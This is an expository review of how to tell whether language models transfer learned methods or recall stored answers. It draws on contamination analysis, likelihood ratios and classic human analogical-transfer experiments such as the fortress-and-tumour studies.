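# Separating transfer from retrieval when language models solve new problems

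## What transfer and recall are, and why a correct answer fits both

When a large language model correctly solves a problem that looks new, it may have applied something it learned on a different problem or in a different setting, which psychologists call transfer. Or it may have reproduced a stored solution to the same problem or a near copy of it, which is answer recall.

Many textbooks state that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 and show a quick way to get there. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101. A language model could produce the same correct answer by using this pairing, adding the numbers one by one, or recalling "5,050" as the stored answer to the question.

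Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that by late 2026 AI systems had proved results absent from the literature, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The question is therefore which answers rest on recall and how far the others go beyond it.

### Training, weights and context

The same training produces both recall and transfer. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. The function depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights on a huge body of text so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *Reinforcement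 Pre-Training* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all positions t in a text, of log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where xₜ is the token at position t and θ stands for the weights. If a training page contains the problem of adding the numbers from 1 to 100, followed by the answer 5,050, weights that store the answer and weights that compute it both raise this quantity, so the formula does not distinguish between them.

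Two further stages usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, curated set of prompts with good responses, which encourages traits such as following instructions, according to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. For mathematics, a program can often check the final answer and issue the reward automatically, so the model is rewarded for answering 5,050 however it arrived at that number.

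What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, spread over billions of numbers, and cannot be looked up entry by entry. The context is the text the model processes while it works, including the question, any attached documents and its own output so far. Liu describes how the software around a model can add to the context by running a literature search when the model's output requests one and appending the results. A published solution can therefore end up in the answer even if it was never in the training data, so experimenters who want to study what the weights hold test the model closed-book, without web search or other access to published solutions.

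A model can fail to use a fact it learned in fine-tuning even though it can use the same fact when it appears in context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. For the key group of celebrities, the name always came before the description in the dataset, and the researchers gave the model the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in its context, the model (Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old one) answered nearly all of these reversed questions correctly. After plain fine-tuning on the dataset, its accuracy was close to zero because it always favoured names that had appeared in the answer position during training.

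In-context learning does not always beat fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues got some above-chance reversals from fine-tuning when the facts belonged to a larger set of related facts, and *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning did better when training and test strings came from the same artificial language. Still, a model that fails to use a method from its training may use it readily when it appears in the prompt, so the failure is weak evidence that the model cannot apply the method at all.

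### Two meanings of "retrieval"

Discussions of this subject often contrast "retrieval" with transfer, which can be confusing because psychologists also use the word for a step within transfer. Both uses appear in one encyclopedia article, Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*. Gentner divides analogical transfer into retrieving an earlier case from memory, mapping it onto the present one, and evaluating the resulting inferences. The article also covers the dispute over whether GPT-3 and GPT-4 solved analogy problems or found the answers in their training data. Retrieval in this second sense is answer recall. The step within transfer is better called source access, which means finding in memory a different problem whose method applies.

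A second problem shows what source access involves. The task is to list every subset of a set of ten objects and count the entries in all the lists. The sum from 1 to 100 can serve as the source, the problem learned first, and the subset problem is then the target. The two have almost no surface similarity, which is likeness in wording, objects and topic, but they do have structural similarity, which is likeness in the relations that determine the solution. Each subset pairs with the set of objects it leaves out, and their sizes add up to 10, just as the paired numbers in the sum add up to 101. The 1,024 subsets form 512 pairs, so the lists contain 5,120 entries.

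Transfer here involves three steps that answer recall does not. Source access is thinking of the pairing trick. Mapping is matching numbers to subsets and partners to partners. Evaluation is checking that the borrowed steps still work for subsets. They do, because no subset is its own partner, so none is left over. In the sum from 1 to 99, by contrast, 50 has no partner and must be added separately.

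People often fail to think of a relevant case that they remember and could have used, as in the well-known experiments where a military story contained the idea needed to solve a medical problem. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, set out to measure access to memory separately from the judged soundness of a match. They predicted that access would depend heavily on surface similarity, while judged soundness would depend on shared relations. For a language model, the equivalent question about access arises only when the source case is in the weights. An experimenter who puts the source in the context has already done much of the finding for the model.

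Some critics use "approximate retrieval" more loosely, to mean everything a model does when it generates text word by word. By that definition, a proof of a new theorem would also be retrieval, and no experiment could show that a model does more than retrieve.

### Degrees of reuse

Several cases fall between copying an answer and inventing a method. In every row of the table except the last, the solver has already seen the sum from 1 to 100 together with the pairing trick.

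| Degree of reuse | Problem | Answer | What the solver needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | Add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, in the wording of the textbook | 5,050 | The stored answer |
| Paraphrase | A pile of logs has 1 log in the top row, 2 in the next, and so on down to 100. How many logs? | 5,050 | The stored answer, once the solver recognises the problem |
| Known template, new values | Add the whole numbers from 1 to 250 | 31,375 | The stored procedure with new numbers |
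| Known method, new kind of problem | Count the entries in all subsets of ten objects | 5,120 | Access to the pairing trick, and a mapping |
| Combination of methods | Add the whole numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5 | 2,418 | Pairing, plus a correction for numbers counted twice |
| New method | Add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, for a solver that has only ever added one number at a time | 5,050 | Invention of a shortcut such as pairing |

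The last row contains the same problem as the first. The degree of reuse depends on both the problem and what a particular solver has met before, so nobody can determine it from the problem alone. The same difficulty arises in practice with the divisibility question. A version with a limit of 1,000 is the first problem in Project Euler, a popular collection of programming puzzles, and a model trained on solutions to that puzzle needs only to reuse a known template.

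Even the top row combines different cases. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) sorts word-for-word reproduction of training text into three kinds: recitation of passages that occur many times in the data, reconstruction of passages that follow a predictable pattern, and recollection of passages that are neither. For example, a model that outputs the numbers from 1 to 100 in order exactly matches text in many training documents, but it could do so without having stored any of them.

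*OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, uses training and test problems to separate three kinds of generalization. Exploratory generalization extends a known skill to harder cases. Compositional generalization combines several learned strategies. Transformative generalization requires a different way of thinking about the problem, such as replacing a case-by-case count with an argument that works backwards.

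### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers who ask whether transfer is "genuine" draw the boundary between transfer and recall in different places. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) treats play in known positions as drawing on recall and play in any novel position as demanding generalization.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, set a stricter standard. They reserve "reasoning" for a multi-step search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the solver has found so far. They place memorization (near-exact reproduction) and comprehension (learned associations that survive a paraphrase) below reasoning. They imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The next question of that type is new to both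 models, but the first may have to reason to answer it, while the second may need only a practised pattern.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates the information a model holds about a specific dataset from the information it holds about the process that generated the data. This distinction doesn't rely on degrees of difficulty. In the running example, the string "5,050" beside its question belongs to the dataset, and the rule that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 belongs to the process.

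Research mathematics sets a still higher standard for novelty. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) graded the devices in proofs from a large collection of AI-written manuscripts as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. One recurring pattern was an established method applied in a new setting, such as a 2009 theorem about circuits used in number theory. A psychologist would call that a striking case of far transfer, meaning transfer to a very different task or setting. On Xie's scale, such an application can rank as a new combination, one grade below new, and "new" means only that a literature search found no precedent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points to another variable, how much prior mathematics the system starts from. A system that starts from the bare foundations and rediscovers known theorems would still count as making discoveries.

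Where to draw the line between recall and transfer is therefore partly a choice that depends on the purpose. An examiner worried about leaked papers cares whether the answer was stored, an engineer cares whether the procedure works on next month's figures, and a journal editor cares whether the idea is new to the field. A single answer can also involve both recall and transfer. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that models that memorized wrong labels did so using their existing mechanisms for generalizing, and *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) found that models could generalize from material they had first learned by rote. The boundary between paraphrasing a problem and changing its values is the easiest to test, because the stored answer is no longer correct once the values change, and the test doesn't require a theory of creativity. Success beyond that boundary still doesn't show how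 far the transfer went, from near transfer (to a closely similar task) to far transfer.

### What makes a result diagnostic

An observation helps to decide between two explanations only to the extent that it is more probable under one than the other. The standard measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the model transfers divided by its probability if the model recalls. An observer updates the odds of transfer by multiplying them by this ratio.

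Suppose the probability of a correct answer to the original problem is 0.9 under recall and 0.8 under transfer, since a worked solution can go wrong. The likelihood ratio of transfer to recall for a correct answer is then 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so an observer who started at even odds lowers the probability of transfer only slightly, from 50 to 47 per cent. If the problem is altered so that the stored answer is wrong, the probabilities might be 0.1 under recall and 0.75 under transfer. A correct answer now favours transfer by 7.5 to 1, which raises the probability of transfer from 50 to 88 per cent, or from 20 to 65 per cent for a more sceptical observer. A wrong answer to the altered problem has probability 0.9 under recall and 0.25 under transfer, so it favours recall by 3.6 to 1.

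A model is less likely to answer the altered item correctly under either hypothesis, but the altered item is still the better test because the gap between the two probabilities is larger. A benchmark on which models score 95 per cent may therefore provide less evidence about transfer than one on which they score 60 per cent.

The ratio depends mostly on the figure of 0.1, which can be wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the altered version was also in the training data, and that a recalling model would then succeed with probability 0.9. Its overall chance of success rises to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the ratio drops from 7.5 to about 2.9. Adding items does not necessarily fix this, because likelihood ratios multiply across items only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. Results on ten altered problems that all appear on one leaked worksheet are not independent.

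### The rival explanations

A model can succeed without transfer in three ways. The simplest is that it has already seen the answer. Nwadike and colleagues point out that contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in training data, turns a test of problem solving into a test of memory. Lampinen and colleagues guarded against contamination by building facts out of invented words ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and confirming that the model scored near chance before it was given the facts.

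A near copy of a problem in the training data can also let a model answer by recall, and it is harder to find than an exact copy because a search for the exact wording will miss it. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) discusses a problem, posed in 1980 and listed as open, that turned out to be nearly identical to one in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

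A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. A blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, and clues in the wording can raise that rate. Lampinen and colleagues therefore chose wrong options that were true of some other item in the dataset, so that a familiar-looking phrase did not reveal the answer.

A model may also fail because it misunderstood the instruction. If it is asked for the sum from 1 to 100 without the multiples of 7 and outputs 5,050, it may be reciting, or it may have lost track of the exception. A comprehension check, such as asking whether 14 belongs in the sum, helps to distinguish the two. Misreading is common enough to matter. Of 200 solutions that Feng and colleagues graded from their research system, 63 were correct under some reading of the question but only 13 under the intended one.

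The altered problem may also be harder. Adding the numbers from 1 to 48,317 uses the same trick as before but requires a much longer multiplication, where even a solver that has mastered the method can make a mistake. If the extra work lowers the chance of success under transfer from 0.75 to 0.3, a failure favours recall by only about 1.3 to 1, instead of 3.6 to 1. To rule this out, an experimenter needs a control that takes as much work but leaves the familiar problem intact, such as computing 48,317 × 48,318 on its own.

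## Human experiments that teach one problem and test another

Psychologists who study transfer in people face the same ambiguity, and they usually resolve it by teaching the source problem themselves. The experimenter picks a target problem that few people can solve, teaches the source problem to one randomly chosen group but not to another, and compares how often the two groups solve the target. Random assignment makes students who already know the answer about equally likely to end up in either group. The difference between the groups therefore measures the effect of the lesson, even if nobody knows what each student had read before.

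### The fortress and the tumour

The military story and medical problem mentioned earlier come from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980). The target problem was the radiation problem, which the psychologist Karl Duncker had already studied. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weaker rays would spare the tissue but have no effect on the tumour. The task is to find a way for a doctor to destroy the tumour with rays and leave the tissue intact.

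One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Gick and Holyoak called this the dispersion solution. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants had found it, both with prompting, so any effect of a lesson would be easy to see.

The source was a story about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress. Many roads lead there, and all are mined. Small groups can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. The story shares almost no surface features with the radiation problem, but its parts correspond closely to the parts of that problem.

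| Fortress story | Radiation problem |
|---|---|
| A fortress in the middle of a country | A tumour inside the body |
| A general with an army | A doctor with rays |
| Only the whole army can capture the fortress | Only strong rays can destroy the tumour |
| A large force on one road sets off the mines | Strong rays along one path destroy healthy tissue |
| Small groups pass safely but are too weak alone | Weak rays do no harm but are too weak alone |
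| Small groups converge from different roads | Weak rays converge from different directions |

The match is imperfect because the mines would destroy the army itself, whereas strong rays destroy the tissue around them. The story also describes roads radiating "like spokes on a wheel", while the medical problem includes no mention of multiple paths. Several students said this phrase helped them.

In Gick and Holyoak's first experiment, with ten students per group, the general's solution varied from story to story. All ten students who read about the divided army proposed the dispersion solution, compared with none of the ten who read no story. In another version, the general finds one road without mines, and 70 per cent of its readers suggested sending the rays down an open passage such as the oesophagus, compared with 20 per cent of the other students. In a third version, the army digs a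 tunnel, and 80 per cent of its readers suggested some kind of operation, which the problem rules out, compared with 43 per cent of the others. Each story made its own solution more common, even when that solution was a bad one. General practice with puzzles could have raised success overall, but it would not explain this pattern.

The experimenter had talked with these students and sometimes reminded them of the story, so the second experiment used printed booklets. It also tested how much of the analogy students needed. One group read the fortress story. Another read a story in which the general must stage a parade visible in every part of the country at the same time. The general again divides the army and sends it down different roads, and the wording is almost the same, but there is no enemy and there are no mines. A control group read no story. Both story groups received a hint that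 the story might help, and they could look back at it.

Two people scored the answers independently, without knowing which group each student was in. A complete dispersion solution had to include low-intensity rays from different directions at the same time, while a partial solution needed at least the different directions. Students reported on a final questionnaire whether they had known the answer beforehand, and Gick and Holyoak discarded the data of one student who had.

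Of the 47 students given the fortress story, 76 per cent produced a complete or partial dispersion solution, compared with 49 per cent of the 45 given the parade story and 8 per cent of the 50 given no story. Since the two stories describe the general's solution almost identically, the fortress group's higher rate is evidence that many students also used the match between the story's problem and the one they had to solve. The parade group's advantage over the group with no story shows that a partial match can still help a great deal.

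The stories also made some other ideas less common. In the control group, 28 per cent of students suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 16 per cent after the parade story and 2 per cent after the fortress story. A source can therefore affect which wrong or alternative answers people give, which an experimenter who records only successes will miss.

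In a third experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves before trying the radiation problem. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, 9 (41 per cent) went on to find the dispersion solution, compared with 3 of the other 23 (13 per cent). Because students were not randomly assigned to these two groups, those who solved the first problem may simply have been better at such puzzles. Gick and Holyoak acknowledged this, and relied partly on students' reports that the first problem had helped.

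### What a hint reveals

A person who has learned a relevant source can still fail to recall it, notice that it bears on the problem, or apply it. In the experiments so far, students had the story in front of them and knew that it might be useful, so only the last kind of failure was likely. In Gick and Holyoak's fourth experiment, students instead memorised three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, and wrote each one out from memory. After a short break, they received the radiation problem without the stories in front of them. In the instructions, 12 students were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, and the other 15 were not.

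Eleven of the 12 students with the hint (92 per cent) produced the dispersion solution, compared with 3 of the 15 without it (20 per cent). Two of those three gave only partial solutions and reported that they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one student made the connection unprompted. Both groups had recalled about the same amount of the fortress story (32.1 and 33.5 of its 43 statements, on average), so forgetting doesn't explain the difference.

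The groups were small. For 3 successes out of 15, an exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4 to 48 per cent. The experiment is strong evidence that the hint matters, but it gives only a rough idea of how often people make the connection alone.

Together with a group that receives no source, the hint and no-hint groups separate three quantities. Success with no source measures prior ability, b. With a source but no hint, students must both find the source and apply it. With a hint, they need only apply it. Suppose that a student who could not otherwise solve the problem finds the source with probability a and, having found it, applies it with probability m. The expected success rates are then:

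- no source: b
- source without a hint: b + (1 − b)am
- source with a hint: b + (1 − b)m

Subtracting b from the last two rates and dividing one by the other gives the probability of source access:

a = (no-hint rate − no-source rate) / (hint rate − no-source rate)

*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives round figures for success in a typical experiment of this kind: 10 per cent with no source story, 30 per cent with a source story but no hint, and 75 per cent with a hint. These figures give a = 20/65, or about 31 per cent, and m = 65/90, or about 72 per cent. On this estimate, most students could use the story, but fewer than a third thought of it. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus interpret the same pattern to mean that people store the story but fail to access it.

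The formula assumes that the hint only directs students to the source. But a hint may also make them try harder, and it can make the search unrealistically easy. Gick and Holyoak pointed out that their students could have tested each of the three stories in turn, which nobody could do with everything they have ever learned.

Their fifth experiment dropped the two irrelevant stories to make the fortress story easier to retrieve. Of 17 students who read and recalled the fortress story before seeing the radiation problem, 41 per cent found the dispersion solution without a hint. Another 20 students worked on the problem for ten minutes, read and recalled the story, and then returned to the problem. When they returned, 35 per cent found the solution, so having the unsolved problem in mind did not make the story's relevance easier to notice. After a hint, the total across the two groups rose to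 76 per cent.

People sometimes solve a problem after a break, so the interruption alone might have helped. To check this, ten more students followed the same schedule with an irrelevant story instead of the fortress story. One solved the problem before the break, and nobody solved it afterwards, even after being asked to use the story.

*Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, a later doctoral thesis by Bauernschmidt, replicated the effect of the hint. Students who read the story and received the hint did significantly better than students who read the story without the hint and students who never read it. Students who read the story without the hint did no better than those who never read it, so the experiment showed no sign of spontaneous transfer.

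### Crossing surface and structural similarity

Holyoak and Koh proposed that each feature a new problem shares with a remembered one adds some activation to that memory, which comes to mind once the total passes a threshold. If so, shared surface features should help people recall the earlier problem even when those features are irrelevant to the solution, but they should matter much less once someone has pointed the earlier problem out.

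To test this, Holyoak and Koh wrote four versions of a story about an expensive light bulb with a damaged filament, again with the radiation problem as the target. In the version closest to the target, a strong laser could repair the filament but would break the glass around it, so the solution is to aim several weak lasers from different directions. Replacing the lasers with ultrasound reduced the surface similarity to X-rays. Other versions reduced the structural similarity by removing the danger to the glass and saying instead that no single machine was powerful enough. These versions still require several machines, but not different directions to protect the glass.

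Each of the four groups had 15 or 16 students, who read one version of the story, summarised it and did some unrelated reasoning problems before trying the radiation problem. Questions about the story then served as a hint. The table gives the percentage who thought of aiming rays from different directions, which Holyoak and Koh called the convergence solution.

| Source story | Before the hint | In total, including after the hint |
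|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Replacing lasers with ultrasound lowered the average success rate before the hint from 51 to 26 per cent, but total success, including solutions found after the hint, was nearly the same (68 against 64 per cent). Changing the constraint lowered success before the hint from 54 to 23 per cent, and total success still differed (78 against 54 per cent). Surface similarity therefore mainly affected whether students thought of the story, while structural similarity also affected whether they could use it.

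The materials were not perfectly matched. Ultrasound could not plausibly weld a broken filament, so in the ultrasound versions it shakes apart a filament that has fused together. Holyoak and Koh argued that shaking something apart is, if anything, more like destroying a tumour, which would have worked against the difference they found. Part of the structural effect may also have arisen because some students learned a less useful lesson from their story. In their summaries, 66 per cent of students with the fragile-glass stories mentioned the different directions, compared with 30 per cent of those with the other stories. Holyoak and Koh also cautioned that they had changed only one surface feature, and that changing several at once might make a source harder to apply even after students had found it.

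### Two sources and a general schema

One way to overcome surface differences is to teach the same idea more than once. In a 1983 study that Holyoak and Koh summarised, Gick and Holyoak gave some students two stories with the same solution. One was the fortress story, and in another a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw water on it at the same moment. Other students read one such story and an unrelated one. All the students wrote down how their two stories were alike. Those who had read two relevant stories were significantly more likely to solve the radiation problem, both before and after a hint.

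Gick and Holyoak proposed that comparing the stories led students to form a schema, a general description of the problem and its solution that leaves out details such as the soldiers or the fire. Students whose comparisons captured more of the shared solution were more likely to solve the target problem. If the explanation is right, these students may have applied a general rule without thinking back to either story. Holyoak and Koh therefore accepted the result as evidence of transfer between different domains, but not as clear evidence of direct analogy from one remembered case.

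It was unclear whether the second story helped by itself or only through the comparison. *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) varied the second story and the comparison separately. Among students given two relevant stories, 47 per cent of those who compared them solved the radiation problem before a hint, against 16 per cent of those who only summarised them. Including solutions after a hint, the rates were similar, at 68 and 74 per cent. Comparison seems to have helped students recognise where the idea applied, since both groups could use it when prompted. Reviewing later work, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) described comparing examples during learning as the best-established way to promote transfer based on shared relations.

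### Whether the setting gave the connection away

A student who reads a strange story and then receives a strange problem from the same experimenter may suspect that the two are related, even without an explicit hint. The no-hint condition would then overestimate how often people find a source by themselves. Spencer and Weisberg raised and tested this objection in 1986 in *Context-dependent effects on analogical transfer*. Their students read two source stories, then received the radiation problem either from the same experimenter or from a course instructor who presented it as a class demonstration. According to Catrambone and Holyoak, very few students transferred the solution without a hint when the setting changed.

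The objection is hard to dismiss for experiments with one source, where the success rate without a hint is only about 20 percentage points above the baseline. It is weaker against the finding that two related stories help more than one, because both groups in that comparison had the same reason to suspect a connection.

Holyoak and Koh tested whether students would transfer a solution from a psychology course to a laboratory problem. Some sections of the course used a textbook that explains the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, 21 students from these sections came to a laboratory and tried to solve the light-bulb problem, with no mention of the course. Seventeen of them (81 per cent) solved it, compared with one of 10 students from sections that used other textbooks. Transfer can therefore occur in a new setting after a delay of several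 days. The students had not been randomly assigned to textbooks, though Holyoak and Koh saw no reason to expect the sections to differ in other ways. More importantly, lasers closely resemble X-rays, so the result doesn't show that people would think of a source as remote as the fortress story.

Catrambone and Holyoak tested remote sources in four further experiments, and at first their results supported Spencer and Weisberg. When half an hour of questionnaires for an unrelated study separated two source stories from the target, only 10 or 11 per cent of students succeeded without a hint, about the usual rate with no source. After a week, only 6 or 7 per cent did. Most of the loss had already occurred after half an hour, which suggested that the main obstacle was the change of context rather than the passage of time. Bassok and Holyoak (1989) count a person's expectations, and not only the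 room, as part of the context, and students who believe they have moved on to another study have little reason to think back to the previous one.

Catrambone and Holyoak then strengthened the training and reworded the target problem to say that the rays would destroy the tumour if they reached it "all at once" at high intensity. This hinted at a feature of the source stories. Students also answered detailed questions about the goals, obstacles and methods that the stories shared, and worked on a third example, about an aquarium. With these changes, 53 per cent solved the problem without a hint, compared with none of the 16 students who had received no source. In the last experiment, 23 students had similar training and returned a week later. They spent 15 minutes on another study before seeing the radiation problem, and 74 per cent solved it without a hint.

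This reply shows that people can transfer a solution from dissimilar stories after a week and a change of context. It doesn't show that the earlier estimates of how often they do so after reading one or two stories were right. Needham and Begg (1991), in *Problem-oriented training promotes spontaneous analogical transfer*, also suspected that spending an hour on three similar problems might have led students to expect a fourth. That expectation is less plausible for the students who came back after a week and began with a different task.

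Needham and Begg found that transfer also depended on how students studied the source. They gave 60 students five stories, each with a solution that the experimenter later explained. Half the students tried to work out why each solution was correct, and the other half tried to memorise the stories. On five matching target problems, with no hint, the first group solved 90 per cent and the second 69 per cent, even though the first group had almost always failed to explain the source solutions. The second group did better on a recall test, so good recall of a source is a poor guide to how readily someone will use it.

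Contamination affected this human experiment too. Needham and Begg could not use the radiation problem because their students' textbook discussed it at length. They chose other target problems, which at most 10 per cent of a separate group could solve.

### Separating access, mapping and adaptation

A student given a hint that identifies the source problem must still map it onto the target problem and adapt its procedure to fit. Novick and Holyoak (1991), in *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, separated mapping from adaptation by giving different groups progressively more help.

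The source problem was to find the smallest number of garden plants that leaves 2 over when divided into 10, 4 or 5 equal groups and none when divided into 6. The efficient method starts from the lowest common multiple of 10, 4 and 5, which is 20, and adds 2 to each of its multiples. This gives 22, 42 and so on, and 42 is the first that is divisible by 6.

In the target problem, a marching band has between 45 and 200 members. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave 1 person over, and rows of 5 leave nobody over. The lowest common multiple of 12, 8 and 3 is 24, so the number of members must be one more than a multiple of 24. The candidates in the range are 49, 73, 97, 121, 145, 169 and 193. The answer is 145, the only one divisible by 5.

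All 75 students had studied the garden problem before they tried the band problem. Of those given no hint, 19 per cent successfully transferred the method, compared with 35 per cent of those told only that the garden problem was relevant. The figure was 37 per cent for students who were also told how the ideas corresponded, for example that band members were like plants. It was 50 per cent for students who were told instead which numbers matched (12, 8 and 3 were like 10, 4 and 5, the remainder 1 was like 2, and the exact divisor 5 was like 6).

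The rise from 19 to 35 per cent is consistent with some students failing to think of the garden method without a hint, but the hint also stressed the importance of using it. Students without a hint might have remembered the method and preferred another. Explaining how the ideas corresponded added almost nothing, so students could apparently work that out alone. Telling them which numbers corresponded helped more, but half of that group still didn't fully transfer the method, even though they also knew which earlier problem to use. Most of that half (40 per cent of the group) transferred it partially. In a pilot study, 9 of 11 students who had never managed to transfer the method could still recall it up to two hours after learning it. Adapting the method was therefore a separate difficulty, and a solver who fails after a hint may still have seen the analogy.

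The students' final answers alone would not have revealed the transfer. About 60 per cent of students found the correct number of band members, with no reliable difference between the groups, because they had enough time to use slower methods. Among those who solved the problem, students who used the garden method took an average of 6.2 minutes, compared with 8.8 for the others. Novick and Holyoak pointed to the same pattern in Bassok and Holyoak's work on algebra and physics. Students who had first learned the relevant formulas in algebra were about as accurate on matching physics problems as students who had not, but 72 per cent of the algebra-trained students used those formulas, compared with none of the others.

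## Measuring transfer distance and choosing controls in human studies

In the experiments described so far, researchers taught people a solution and tested whether they applied it to another problem. An older question is how far the effects of practice spread. Around 1900, many educators believed in formal discipline, the theory that the mind consists of general powers such as attention, memory and reasoning, and that exercising a power in one subject strengthens it for all other subjects. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this theory by measuring how well people did a task, training them on a related one, and then retesting them on the original.

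In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. After a thousand or more guesses they had improved, but the improvement carried over only partly to other shapes. All but one person improved more on areas shaped like the training rectangles than on differently shaped ones. Accuracy could differ between almost identical sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses per size, a single difference that large could be chance, so the researchers calculated how many such differences chance would produce. Four of the six sets of results they examined had far more than that.

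In another experiment, people practised marking words that contained both e and s. According to *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*, a chapter on the history of transfer research, they then did better with letter pairs that included e or s, such as e and r, than with pairs that included neither, such as a and n. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task improves another only where the two have identical elements. Thorndike later gave the example of addition, which improves multiplication because multiplying consists largely of adding.

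The same chapter describes an early challenge by Judd, who in 1908 had schoolboys throw darts at an underwater target. The target was not where it appeared to be, because water bends light. Judd explained this principle to half the boys beforehand. At first the explanation made no significant difference, but when Judd changed the depth of the water, the boys who had heard the explanation did considerably better. Judd concluded that what transfers is an abstract principle, combined with practice.

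The two views are closer than they look, because Thorndike and Woodworth counted ideas as possible elements. One example is a person's knowledge that they tend to guess too low, which helps with any shape. The principle of refraction could be an element in the same sense. But the theory predicts nothing if researchers can decide what counts as a shared element after seeing the results. To test it, they have to list the elements of both tasks before measuring transfer.

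### Nine dimensions of distance

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that the dispute over far transfer had made little progress because researchers were using the term for very different things. They proposed nine dimensions along which a learning situation and a test can differ. Three concern content (what a person carries over), and six concern context (when and where the transfer happens).

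The content dimensions are the learned skill, the performance change and the memory demands. A learned skill can be anything from a fixed procedure to a general principle. The performance change is what the researcher measures, such as speed, accuracy or the choice of a better approach. The choice of measure matters because transfer in the marching-band experiment showed up in speed but not in accuracy. Memory demands are low if people only have to carry out a step they have been shown, and higher if they must also recall it and recognise that it applies. A hint about an earlier story lowers the memory demands without changing the other eight dimensions.

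*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, illustrates the context dimensions with a student who takes an introductory genetics course and, over the winter break, talks with a relative about how likely the relative's child is to have brown eyes. The transfer is near on some dimensions, because the knowledge is almost the same, the course was only that semester, and the student both learned and applied the material as an individual. It is far on others, because the place has changed from a classroom to a family gathering, the purpose from coursework to family life, and the form from written questions to conversation.

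Some of the nine dimensions have no good counterpart for a language model. The table adapts them and includes the experiment with fictional celebrities described earlier as an example. In that experiment, the name came first in the training sentences, and the model had to supply it in the test.

| Dimension | For a person | For a language model | In the celebrity experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Procedure or principle | The same | A fact, used in reverse |
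| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or approach | Accuracy, method or length of working | Accuracy |
| Memory demands | Whether the person must recall the source and see that it applies | Whether the source is in the context or only in the weights | Low in context, high after fine-tuning |
| Knowledge domain | Genetics to plant biology, or to economics | The same | No change |
| Physical context | Classroom or home | None | Does not apply |
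| Temporal context | Minutes or years since learning | No effect of time itself, but later training can overwrite what the model learned | Near |
| Functional context | Coursework or everyday life | Exam question or a user's practical request | Statement to test question |
| Social context | Alone or in a group | One model or several working together | One model throughout |
| Modality | Lecture, written test or conversation | Text, code, images or speech, and the question format | Text throughout, but in reversed order |

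The in-context and fine-tuned versions differed mainly in memory demands, and that was enough to move accuracy from one end of the scale to the other. A researcher with only two labels, near and far, would still call the test near transfer because most of its entries are near.

People also have trouble with reversed or rearranged material. Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, combined the results of 122 experiments on whether practice tests help people answer different questions later. The benefit was among the weakest they found when the later test rearranged the cues and answers.

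Similarity of topic can be a poor guide to transfer distance. The biology review compares two studies. In one, students successfully applied what they had learned about bat wings to a new design for aeroplanes. In the other, practice on one concept from a textbook section didn't help students with a second concept from the same section. Bats and aeroplanes are further apart in topic, but knowing how a bat's wing works helps with an aeroplane's, whereas a student can understand how biologists date species without knowing the answer to another question about evolution. The review classes the textbook case as the further transfer. That is reasonable, but as with shared elements, a researcher who decides this only after seeing the failure hasn't explained it.

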